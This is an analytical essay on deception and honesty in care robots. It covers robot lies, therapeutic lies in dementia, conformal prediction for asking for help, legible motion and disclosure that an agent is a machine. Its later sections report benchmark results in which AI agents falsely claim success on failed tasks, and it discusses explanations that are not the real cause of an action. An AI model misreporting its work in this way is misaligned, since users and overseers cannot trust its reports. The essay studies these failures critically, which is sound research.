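On an intention-based account, the robot malfunctioned and produced a false sentence, but it did not deceive her. Danaher's definition gives the same result, because the false statement serves no ulterior end. On the Sharkeys' account, she has been deceived, and the deception was wrong if she goes to bed with the oven on and it starts a fire.

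Now suppose the maker learned in testing that the robot does this, found that customers preferred robots that sounded confident, and shipped it unchanged. The robot works and speaks as before, but its false report now serves a third party's commercial end, so it meets Danaher's definition. It is still hard to call this deception on a strict intention-based account, because nobody at the company wanted this woman to believe anything about her oven, and they only tolerated the risk that she would be misled. That seems a good reason to reject the strict account for robots, since it lets a maker avoid the charge of deception by not looking closely at the errors it profits from.

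Critics usually object that the Sharkeys' view is too broad. If causing a false belief is enough for deception, an honest but mistaken weather forecast deceives people, and the word no longer separates fraud from error. But that distinction matters mainly for deciding whom to blame and how severely. The broad sense works better for deciding what a maker must test and prevent, because a false belief can be just as dangerous whether it comes from fraud or error. Esposito and her colleagues instead hold that a robot can't technically deceive anyone and is only an instrument of deception, which leaves the humans who develop it solely responsible.

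Counting a lie as wrong only if it causes harm has a weakness. Suppose a robot tells a woman that her daughter phoned while she was asleep, when nobody phoned, and she spends a happy afternoon and never finds out. It is hard to identify a harm, but many people would still think that someone had wronged her, because she wanted her daughter to have phoned, not just to believe that she had.

### Whether people think a robot can lie

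Users will apply their own concept of lying, regardless of how philosophers define it. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) lists three features of a typical lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Earlier research found that people give the most weight to the speaker's belief and the least to whether the statement is actually false. In one study, 70% of participants said that a speaker had lied when he tried to deceive someone with a statement that he believed was false but that was actually true.

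Kneer tested whether this concept extends to robots by having 333 American participants read online about a hotel receptionist called Ken. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that Ken was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he says she isn't in the hotel. In one version she is in the office, and in the other she has just gone out, which makes his statement accidentally true.

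When the statement was false, 92% of participants said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said so of the human and 64% of the robot, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, about three quarters or more thought Ken intended to deceive the guest, though they thought so more often of the human when the statement was accidentally true. They blamed the robot and the human about equally.

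These judgments depend heavily on the story, however, because it tells readers what the robot "knows" and "thinks". A person facing a real robot isn't told this. One experiment in Esposito's review suggests how much that matters. A robot played rock-paper-scissors with students and cheated, either by changing its hand after seeing theirs or by announcing the wrong result. Students who saw it change its hand typically thought it was cheating on purpose to win. Those who heard the false announcement more often blamed a mistake or a programming flaw. People may therefore accept that a robot could lie but still take an actual lie for a glitch, which would make it easy for a company to explain the lie away.

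### How people judge the three forms

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested Danaher's division on 498 people recruited online. Each participant read one of three stories:

- **External state:** Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and asks her medical assistant robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago. The robot tells her he will be home soon.
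- **Hidden state:** A housekeeping robot in a holiday rental films while it cleans, including when the guest is there, and the guest doesn't know.
- **Superficial state:** A robot in a shop helps a colleague, Anita, to carry a couch and says it will be sore tomorrow. It can't feel anything, but Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to take over.

Participants rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, from −100 to +100, and how deceptive it was, from 0 to 100. They also said whether the behaviour was deceptive, how they would justify it, and whether anyone else had been deceptive.

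| | External: the husband | Hidden: the filming | Superficial: the sore back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | +22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called it deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Thought nobody else was deceptive | 79% | 20% | 75% |

People rated the lie to Maria and the complaint about a sore back as about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint. So finding something deceptive didn't always lead people to think it wrong. Among those who gave a common justification for the lie, most said it prevented harm and the rest said it spared Maria's feelings. Among those who gave one for the complaint, nearly all said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. Some people defended the filming as security or as a check on the cleaning,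 but more said it was unjustifiable than offered either defence.

In the filming story, 111 people named the owner or manager of the property as a deceiver, and only 16 named the programmer. In the husband story, 36 named a programmer or developer, but most people named nobody besides the robot. In the story about the sore back, 62% of those who thought the robot was programmed still called nobody else deceptive. A company that configures its robots to tell comforting lies may therefore get less blame than it deserves, because people attribute the lies to the robot.

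Each form of deception appeared in only one story, so the results can't show whether people object to the form or to the story's details. For example, the robot's complaint about soreness left another worker with its job, and people might have objected less to a robot that said it was glad to see someone. When Rosero and colleagues asked which behaviour people had been judging, only 60% to 72% in each group explicitly named the intended one. People approved of the lie to Maria on average, but the standard deviation was 59 points, so many disapproved, some of them strongly.

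### What deception does to trust

Reading about Maria is different from being deceived. Esposito and her colleagues looked for experiments in which the robot deceived the participants themselves, and found 16, published between 2010 and 2023. They had 2,663 participants in total, with 1,565 in a single study and 14 in the smallest. The reviewers couldn't pool the results statistically because the experiments measured such different things, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

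Trust generally fell when people noticed the deception. After a robot gave bad suggestions in a memory game, the 37 players rated it as less reliable. In another experiment, a robot denied its mistake and blamed its human partner, and the 14 participants then entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game. Deception sometimes made the interaction more enjoyable. Players found a cheating robot more engaging than an honest one, even though they thought worse of its character.

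Flattery from a robot made a task feel less demanding to 34 older adults than truthful feedback did, but it did not improve their performance. The task combined movement and thinking, and the robot responded with happy surprise even when they had made several errors. The same people struggled to say whether robots may deceive in general, but they became slightly more accepting when the question named a setting such as medicine or education and specified that the deception only benefited humans.

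Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard studied what a robot can do after someone catches it lying. In their driving simulation, as Esposito and colleagues describe it, a robotic assistant lied about police on the road. Of the 20 people who took part in person, 45% followed its advice about their speed, compared with 31% of the 341 who took part online. Those who followed it in person said they thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did. After the drive, participants learned that the robot had lied. It then said nothing about the lie or gave one of several apologies: a plain one, an emotional one, one with an explanation, or one that didn't admit to the lie. Trust fell whatever the robot said, both in person and online. The kind of apology affected how much trust changed online, but none fully restored it.

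An apology can also add to the deception. The review classes emotional apologies as deceptive because the robot pretends to have feelings to excuse its lie. The same goes for a method tested in the study with 1,565 participants, in which robots justified their moral decisions by citing mental states, such as what they wanted. People lost less moral trust in robots that did this, but the explanation is false if the robot doesn't want anything.

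The evidence is thinnest on the kinds of deception that matter most for care robots. Esposito and her colleagues found little research on concealment and omission, or on deception meant to benefit the person deceived, and they call for work on long-term effects. Many of the experiments they reviewed took place in universities. Their searches ended in early 2024, so the review doesn't cover the newer Rosero study, which in any case used written stories. Researchers are still asking when deception meant to help someone is acceptable. The TED_HRI Workshop's *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026) announces a meeting on designing deceptive robots that respect the autonomy of older people, patients and children. It is reasonably safe to say that people trust a robot less once they catch it deceiving them, but no one knows how they would feel about a kind lie from a robot they had lived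 with for a year.

### "Is my husband coming?"

A therapeutic lie is a false statement that a carer makes to someone with dementia for that person's benefit, usually to prevent distress. The story about Maria describes one and leaves the robot few alternatives. Maria's illness is advanced, she will ask again if the robot ignores her, it can't consult her doctor every time, and the truth may bring back painful memories. The woman in the care robot's home has much milder memory loss, so approval of the lie to Maria doesn't necessarily extend to lying to this woman.

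The robot could truthfully answer, "No. He died." On most days she would remember this, and she may need the answer to decide how much to cook or whether to leave the door on the latch. Telling her also treats her as someone entitled to the facts of her own life. On a bad day, though, she may hear it as news. If she then forgets, asks again an hour later and gets the same answer, the robot will have put her through the bereavement twice, with no lasting benefit to her. The robot also can't comfort her as her daughter could.

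The lie is "He'll be home soon." Its defenders can argue that honesty matters because it helps people understand their situation and act on it, but that the truth helps with neither when someone can't retain it, and causes real pain each time. This argument is strong in late-stage dementia but much weaker here, because this woman will act on what she hears. She may lay a second place or refuse to go to bed until he arrives, and the robot will then need another lie to explain why he is late.

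The next morning she may remember both the promise and the fact that he is dead. She could conclude that the robot lies, and then she has no reason to believe it about her pills or the door. She could also conclude that she imagined the conversation, which may be worse, since she already doubts her memory and the robot would have given her a false reason to doubt it more.

Defenders of therapeutic lies can reply that human carers face the same risks and lie anyway. But a good carer can watch the woman's face, change course, and answer to the family for what she said. A robot may misread the woman's distress. The quickest way to stop her question is also the cheapest for the company, so when Danaher asks whose motives the signal serves, the answer may be the company's. Consent could change the case. If the woman had said, while she was well, that she would rather hear a kind lie than learn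 of his death repeatedly, the lie would carry out her wishes. Without her consent, the company would be guessing what she wanted.

The robot might try to avoid both lying and telling her the truth by saying "He isn't here at the moment" or "It's only four o'clock." Both statements are true, but she would conclude from either that he is on his way, so this is paltering. It gives her the same false belief as the lie and protects only the speaker, who can say later that every word was accurate. Danaher repeats an example from Isaac and Bridewell in which someone asks a friend's opinion of a poem and hears "you must have put a lot of work into it". That evasion is normal in polite conversation, and a poet can usually take the hint. A woman asking whether her husband is coming wants a fact, and the robot's evasion doesn't hint at it.

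When redirecting, the robot responds to whatever prompted the question. She may be lonely, or frightened because it is getting dark, and the robot could say "You're thinking about him. Shall we look at the wedding photographs?" It should avoid questions that imply he is alive, such as "What does he like for supper?", and could ask "How did you two meet?" instead. Redirection leaves any false belief uncorrected but doesn't add to it, and it may meet the need that led her to ask. The objection is that it can become another form of evasion. She asked a yes or no question, and a robot that brings out the photograph album every time is managing her rather than answering.

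None of the experiments in the review compared these replies for people with dementia, so the choice rests on argument. By default, the robot should tell this woman the truth, briefly and without details she didn't ask for. If she seems confused that day, the robot can redirect her once, as long as it says nothing to suggest that he is alive. If she asks again, or asks whether he is dead, she has made clear that she wants an answer, so the robot should tell her that he died and offer to ring her daughter.

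## Showing what the robot knows, can do and is about to do

The robot knows the answer when the woman asks about her husband, and the difficulty is how to give it. But when she says "Pass me the blue one", it may not know which one she means, and honesty then means not acting as if it did. She also relies on it for facts that only it can supply, such as where its arm is going, whether it can lift the casserole and whether it locked the door. It can tell her some of these, but she will infer others from its movements and build before it speaks.

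### Deciding when to ask

A language model that plans for a robot will usually produce a fluent next step whether or not it has good grounds for one. It also attaches a probability to each option, but these numbers are unreliable, and options it rates at 80% may be right much less often than that. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a statistical method called conformal prediction to turn the unreliable numbers into a rule for when to ask. Their system, KnowNo, works like this:

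1. Engineers collect example requests of the kind the robot will meet and label the right action for each. This is the calibration set.
2. For each example, the language model writes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
3. Each example gets a score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the right action. A high score means the model did badly on that example.
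4. The engineers choose a target success rate, 1 − ε, where ε is the failure rate they will tolerate. With N examples, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
5. When a new request arrives, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

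The method works because the score of a new request of the same kind as the examples is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of scores. The score therefore has at least a 1 − ε chance of being no higher than q, in which case the right action is among the options the robot kept.

Suppose the care company has nine examples and wants 80% success. The model gave the right actions probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. Each example's score is one minus that probability. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the cutoff comes from the eighth-lowest score, 0.65, and the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. When the woman says "Pass me the blue one", the model gives the mug 0.50, the cardigan 0.38, the vase 0.08 and anything else 0.04, so the robot asks whether she wants the mug or the cardigan. Later she says "Bring me my tea." The mug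 gets 0.72, the flask 0.20 and everything else less than 0.10, so the robot brings the mug without asking.

If the company wants 90%, it has to use the ninth score, 0.85, which lowers the threshold to 0.15. The flask now stays in the set, so the robot asks about the tea as well. A 95% target requires a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. The company would need at least 19 examples for a 95% target to be useful.

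Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. The basic guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so they also tightened the threshold to make it hold, with 99% probability, for the set they have. For multi-step tasks, they scored each example by the step on which the model was least confident in the right action, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

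### What the guarantee leaves out

The researchers tested KnowNo on two real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's partly stated preferences. A mobile robot in an office kitchen handled requests like "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. The comparison method added options in order of probability until their combined probability passed a cut-off, which the researchers tuned to produce plans as good as KnowNo's.

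| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple cut-off | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |
| | Simple cut-off | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met their targets, but only 76% of tasks in the kitchen succeeded, because the robot could not always carry out its plans. The guarantee holds only if it can, if the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, and if the person answers the robot's questions correctly. The guarantee also covers only the average success rate across requests. A robot with a 90% success rate could get every cushion right and make most of its mistakes with medicines, so a company concerned about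 medicines should calibrate for them separately.

The method doesn't, however, require a good language model, though a worse one has to ask more questions. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, the plans still met the target, but the system asked questions about 86% of requests. I find this the method's most attractive feature, since it makes the robot's ignorance visible to the user. They also tried having the model declare itself "certain" or "uncertain", but this gave users no control over the error rate.

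Somebody still has to choose the target. A surgical robot, for example, should have a much lower tolerance for error than one that tidies a living room (Princeton Engineering, 2024). A care company has a commercial reason to tolerate more errors, because a robot that keeps asking questions seems stupid. The questions also burden the woman. In the sorting test, KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of trials, although the researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose.

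Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and extend the method. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner so that fewer options pass the threshold, and reports smaller sets and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that navigate by verbal instructions. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies it to translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal notation for requirements about order and timing, such as "don't vacuum until she is up". Recognising ambiguity remains an unsolved underlying problem. KnowNo and two other conformal methods all struggled on a later set of written kitchen requests.

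### Movement that shows where it is going

Once the robot has chosen the mug, the woman benefits from knowing this before its hand arrives. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knew the goal would expect, and legible if it lets her infer the goal from the movement. Handwriting shows the difference, since people use their usual scrawl in a diary but write more carefully in a note for someone else.

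Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score the legibility of a path ξ as follows:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | path up to time t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G\* is the robot's actual goal, and P is the probability an observer assigns to that goal after seeing the path up to time t. The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement (it can be the time remaining), so a path scores higher if it reveals the goal at the start rather than at the end. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

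To calculate P, the robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect it to move efficiently, an idea they take from psychological research on how people interpret actions. For each possible goal G, this gives:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C − V(Q, G)) ÷ exp(−V(S, G))

P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. C is the cost of the path so far, for example its length. V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the hand's current position Q to the goal, and V(S, G) is the lowest possible cost from the starting point S. A goal is therefore more probable if the movement so far would be a sensible way to reach it than if it would be a detour.

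Suppose a red cup and a blue cup stand 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, the red one 10 cm to the left and the blue one 10 cm to the right. The robot is reaching for the blue one. The most predictable path is a straight line. Halfway along it, the hand is 20.6 cm from the blue cup and 25 cm from the red one. If the observer scores paths by length in units of 10 cm and treats the cups as equally likely beforehand, they give the blue cup a probability of about 61%, which is little better than a guess. If the hand instead swings out so that it is 10 cm further to the right at this point, the path becomes slightly longer. The hand is still 20.6 cm from the blue cup but is now 32 cm from the red one, and the probability rises to about 76%.

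Exaggeration doesn't always help. With a third cup in the middle, the most legible way to reach for it is straight ahead, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the others. Dragan and Srinivasa also show a legible path that passes closer to an obstacle than people would expect. If the obstacle is a hot kettle or the woman's hand, the robot should take a safer path, even if it is less legible.

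### What people made of legible motion

They tested the theory on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a reaching movement by a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a measure that rewarded early correct answers, the legible paths scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Other participants rated how well each path matched their expectations, and the predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both effects were statistically small.

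HERB was the exception, because people found its legible path at least as expected as its direct one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought it would reach from the side because its big hand would otherwise knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula depends on knowing what the observer considers efficient, and people may not agree on that for an unfamiliar robot. The woman will have lived with her robot for months, which should help, but a visiting nurse won't have had that experience.

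In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), exaggerating a robot's motion made it more legible up to a limit, beyond which observers grew less confident about what the robot intended. They may suspect that it is malfunctioning or pursuing another goal. The paper's solution was to cap how inefficient a path may be, though the right cap has to be found through tests with people.

These were mostly judgements about videos. In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tried the approach in a physical task that people and a robot did together, and reports better performance, smoother collaboration and more trust and comfort. The thesis extends the same mathematics to deception. A robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which one will suggest the wrong goal, so makers that install this ability should have to say what they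 use it for.

Legible motion only helps if she can see the arm, and it only shows where the arm is going. A separate model may produce the speech, so the two can conflict. If the robot says "I'll get your cardigan" while its hand clearly moves toward the mug, one of the signals is false, and the robot should stop and ask rather than leave her to work out which.

### What its appearance promises

People judge what a robot can do before it moves. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks, a roboticist for almost fifty years whose companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that a robot's appearance is a promise about its abilities and intelligence, and that people won't accept the robot unless it delivers on that promise or slightly exceeds it. The Roomba is a flat disc with a handle. It looks as if it can clean floors and be picked up, and it can do the first and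 allows the second. It doesn't look as if it can climb stairs or wash windows. The Packbot, a military robot, has tracks like a small tank and looks as if it can cross rubble. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it climbed debris-covered stairs so that workers could read the gauges in the damaged reactor buildings.

Brooks sells robots and worries about disappointing customers. He draws on his own experience rather than experiments. The ethical concern is stronger than the commercial one, because a customer who overestimates a robot may lean on it before she learns its limits. A humanoid care robot has arms and hands, so a woman who feels unsteady will reasonably assume that it can catch her. If it can't, the maker has a duty to tell her so clearly, and a warning in the manual isn't enough. Brooks (2024), in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people who see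 an AI system do one task overestimate what else it can do, so a successful demonstration can make the problem worse.

He also thinks a new robotic technique needs at least ten years of improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. At that success rate, a robot attempting 20 chores a day would fail about once every seven weeks. Users will see most current household robots fail far more often.

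Failure can be informative if the robot shows it well. If an arm that can't lift a full casserole just stops, the woman using it won't know whether it has broken, misheard or given up. Roboticists have developed a method that has the robot perform the motion closest to success within its physical limits. The arm might grip the handles and pull upwards while the dish stays where it is. In a user study, these movements showed people what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't, and people became more willing to work with it.

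This is somewhat theatrical, because the robot may already have calculated that it will fail. I don't think that makes it deceptive as long as the movement shows the true reason. It would be deceptive if the robot strained to lift a dish that it could lift but that the company had told it to leave alone. For a hot or breakable dish, saying "That's too heavy for me" is safer and quicker.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

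A robot's manner also creates expectations. One that nods and says "uh-huh" seems able to follow a conversation. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied what happens when such a robot can't. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper said the same words to all of them, but it made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half the men and stayed still with the rest.

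Each man had two good sessions with the robot and then a bad one. In every session, the men chatted with the robot about a topic such as travel or music, chose the most useful item for a desert island, and ranked five paintings. The robot argued with their choices, and they could change their minds. In the bad session, it interrupted, wandered off the subject and gave illogical reasons. The researchers recorded activity at the front of the brain with a wearable sensor, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, asked about trust, and counted how often the men took the robot's advice.

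Trust fell sharply for both versions, and the robot's influence over decisions dropped by more than half. But people processed the two versions' errors differently. With the expressive robot, activity rose in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. The men with more oxytocin, popularly known as the "love hormone", during this robot's errors trusted it less and took its advice less often. The researchers suggest that the hormone acted as a warning signal, and that the men reacted as they might to someone who had been rude.

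It is less clear that expressiveness made people lose more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, the researchers' own popular account (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), says that errors damaged trust and influence with or without expressiveness, and that the difference was in how the brain handled the moment. The paper's abstract, however, says that expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". The sample was small and all male, and the bad session came last, so tiredness may have played a part. A further analysis that varied the order gave the pattern only weak support, and the proposed chain from brain to hormone to trust to behaviour was exploratory.

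The errors were also breaches of conversational manners. No robot dropped a cup or falsely reported that a door was locked, so the study provides little evidence about the mistakes that matter most in a home. One result even favours expressive robots. According to Drexel's account, the loss of trust in the expressive Pepper was reflected in what the men did, while trust and behaviour were more loosely linked for the motionless one. If that holds up, people may keep taking advice from a plain machine after they have stopped trusting it, which would be a safety concern.

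An animated face shouldn't make a robot seem more reliable than it is, and the maker should get the robot's basic performance right before working on its charm. Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers, says that trust should be "calibrated rather than simply maximized". A robot can help people calibrate their trust by telling them, before it tries a task, that it often gets that task wrong.

### Saying a task is done

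The woman can see whether the robot has brought her the right cup, but from her bed she can't see whether it turned the oven off, so she has to rely on what it tells her. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, leading models claimed success at the end of most of their failed attempts. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate in *CodeActionBench*. They gave AI agents three attempts at each of 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, and a hidden program checked the physical outcome without reporting it to the agent.

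GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts. It falsely claimed success in 15% of those failures and correctly reported failure in 70%. Claude Opus 5 failed about half of its attempts and reported those failures less accurately. With the benchmark's own software, it falsely claimed success in 34.2% of its failures and correctly reported failure in 36.8%. With Anthropic's software, those figures were 26.8% and 29.3%.

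Both benchmarks tested GPT-6 Astra through the same OpenAI software, yet it made false claims in most of its failures on one and in only 15% on the other. The tasks, the controls and the information available to the agent all differed, and no one has isolated which of these caused the gap. A care company can't use a low rate on a published benchmark to predict how often its own robot will wrongly say that the oven is off, so it has to measure that in homes like its clients'.

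Robots sometimes make false reports because they check their movements instead of the result. Suppose a robot turns a key a full quarter-turn and detects that its motors completed the movement. If the door was ajar, the bolt slid into empty air and the house is still open. Bai and colleagues found that checks on individual actions don't guarantee that the whole task succeeded, and Lyu and colleagues saw tasks fail after the robot had completed every commanded motion. The robot needs a separate check on the result the person cares about, which here means pulling on the door.

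Robots may not make fewer false reports on simpler chores. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined software agents doing tasks in simulated personal apps. Among systems that explicitly announced completion, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures, and the rates were higher on easier tasks because agents declared success after checking very little. AI judges also tended to reward the confident wording that accompanied false claims, so having a second model read the robot's report is a poor safeguard. It would be better for the second model to look at the oven, since a fresh look at the final images caught most of the false claims in Bai's tests.

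Some agents make the opposite mistake and finish without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report success in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success only four times. In a home, a missing report can also do harm. If the robot feeds the cat and doesn't say so, the woman may feed it again, and the same mistake with medicine would be worse.

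The same paper found agents that reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the scene or used the report as a default way to end the episode, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The fix depends on the cause, because better cameras won't help a robot that reports success by default.

Reliable models can also be slow. Shaji and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet completed both of their household tasks every time but took 30 to 150 seconds per request, too long for a robot that has to react quickly. A robot can be honest about the delay by saying "I'm still checking." When it reports a result, it should give its evidence, as in "The oven's off. The light has gone out." If it can't see the light, it should say that it turned the dial but couldn't check.

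### Whether its explanation is the real reason

If the robot goes to the wrong cupboard and the woman asks why, it will be able to give a plausible answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes between whether writing out its reasoning helps a robot perform better and whether that reasoning reflects the process that produced the movement. Developers have mostly trained for performance, which can improve without the robot's explanations becoming any truer.

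When developers do consider truthfulness, they usually check whether the robot's movement agrees with its text. Wu and colleagues tried to close the gap between the two by comparing the written plan with the physical outcome of the robot's actions. But agreement doesn't show that the text gives the cause of the movement. The robot might say "I'm going round the chair because you're sitting there" and then go round it, even though it would have taken the same route past an empty chair.

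A more direct test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the robot behaves differently. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes an earlier experiment of this kind on a robot model called DeepThinkVLA. Corrupting the names of objects in the written reasoning affected how well the model did its tasks. Changing the order of the steps, changing the spatial terms or making the text incoherent made little difference. For this model at least, a statement like "I'm reaching for the mug" was connected to what the arm did, but one like "first I'll go left, then forward" had little effect on it. The paper's own system tries to predict from the partly written reasoning whether it will turn out correct, and corrects it before the robot moves. That improves the reasoning, but it can improve the movement only where the movement depends on the reasoning.

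This was one model in simulation, and others may differ, but the result suggests that makers should let a robot give only explanations they can back up. If a safety rule stopped the arm because a sensor detected contact, the robot can say "I stopped because I touched something", and the maker can confirm this from the log. If a learned model sent the arm to the wrong cupboard, the true answer may be "I don't know why I went there." That is unsatisfying, but an invented reason would mislead the woman about how to prevent the mistake next time.

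### "Did I take my pills?"

It is noon. The robot was with the woman in the kitchen until 8:10, went to the hall to charge, and came back at 9:00. It didn't see her take her pills, but she usually takes them at breakfast, which often lasts beyond 8:10.

A model trained to be helpful might infer that she probably took them. Suppose she remembers on nine mornings out of ten, and the robot sees her take them on 40% of those mornings. The chance that she took them unseen is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and the chance that she forgot is 0.10. If the robot saw nothing, the probability that she took them is 0.54 ÷ 0.64, or about 84%, so a confident "yes" would be wrong on about one such morning in six.

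"No" would be worse, and "I didn't see you take them" has the same problem, though less obviously. It is true, but if the robot doesn't mention the 50 minutes it missed, she will probably conclude that she forgot and take a second dose. "I don't know" is honest but leaves out what the robot did observe. A better answer is "I can't tell. I was away between ten past eight and nine, and I didn't see you take them the rest of the time. Please wait while I look in the box." Whether waiting is safer depends on the medicine, so the nurse should decide that in advance and the company should build her answer into the robot.

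Conformal prediction would lead to the same conclusion. With a demanding target, both "she took them" and "she didn't" would stay in the prediction set, and the robot would ask for help. But the guarantee assumes that the person who helps gives the right answer, and this woman is asking because she doesn't know it. If the robot asked her whether she remembered taking them, it would be treating a guess as data, so it has to get help from another source.

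So the robot goes to the pill box, moving directly enough that the woman can see where it is heading, and holds the box where they can both look at it. If this morning's compartment is still full, it can tell her that these pills are still there. If the compartment is empty, that shows only that someone took the pills out. A dispenser log showing an opening at twenty past eight would make it more likely that she took them, but she might have put them down beside her cup and forgotten them. The robot should therefore say "The box was opened at twenty past eight" rather than "You took them at twenty past eight." If its fingers can't manage the lid, it should say so rather than report that it has checked. If the box doesn't settle the question, the robot should ring the nurse and tell the woman that it is doing so.

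## Telling people that it is a machine, who controls it and what it records

When the robot phones the nurse about the pills, she hears only a pleasant voice. She may take it for a new colleague at the care company and assume that a person has looked in the pill box. The robot can prevent this by opening the call with "This is the care robot, not a person." In the woman's living room, people can see the robot, but some are still unsure that it is a machine. Its body also doesn't show whether an employee is steering it or whether it is storing its camera footage.

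### That it is a machine

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), computer scientists and legal scholars in Canada, explain in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that a written contract can be void if one party deceived the other about who they were, but that when people meet in person, courts presume they know whom they are dealing with. Berzuk and colleagues think social robots disrupt this presumption. Most adults know that a robot isn't alive, but they still don't respond to it as a mere machine.

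Some people do mistake a machine for a person. A visitor could take a lifelike android behind a reception desk for an employee, and an animated character on a video call may look like a person with a poor connection. Google's phone assistant Duplex, which books restaurant tables, added "um" and "ah" to its speech, and the people it called thought it was human. Infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, according to research that Berzuk and colleagues cite, and children tell robots secrets that they would keep from an adult. Someone with dementia may see a robot's arms and face, hear its kind voice and conclude that a carer has come. Even if told that it is a robot, they may forget within hours.

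People who know they are facing a robot can still misjudge what sort of machine it is. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *The presence of eyes affects perception of mind in robots*, participants automatically associated robots that had eyes with a greater capacity to act and feel. A robot that says only "I'm a robot" therefore leaves other questions open, such as whether it can see the person it is talking to.

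It is still worth telling people that an agent is a machine. Heesen (2026), in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, points out that people expect a speaker to tell the truth, to mean what they say and to want mutual understanding. She argues that AI systems which imitate humans exploit these expectations but cannot reciprocate them, and that labelling such systems is necessary to uphold the norms. A nurse who knows that a machine has phoned her can ask what its sensors recorded, but if she mistakes it for a colleague, she will probably ask what it thinks happened.

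### What the disclosure costs

People may cooperate less once they know they are dealing with a machine. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but either can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. The study recruited 698 people online, who each played at least 50 rounds with one partner. Of the 350 who played with a human, 170 were told the truth and 180 were told that their partner was a bot. Of the 348 who played with a bot, 188 were told the truth and 160 were told that it was human.

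The bot used a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes long defection. People cooperated with it 46% of the time, compared with 41% for human partners. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less with any partner they believed to be a bot, which cancelled the bot's advantage. The label made no reliable difference in the first round, but by the second and third rounds, people who thought they had a bot were cooperating less, regardless of how their partner had behaved.

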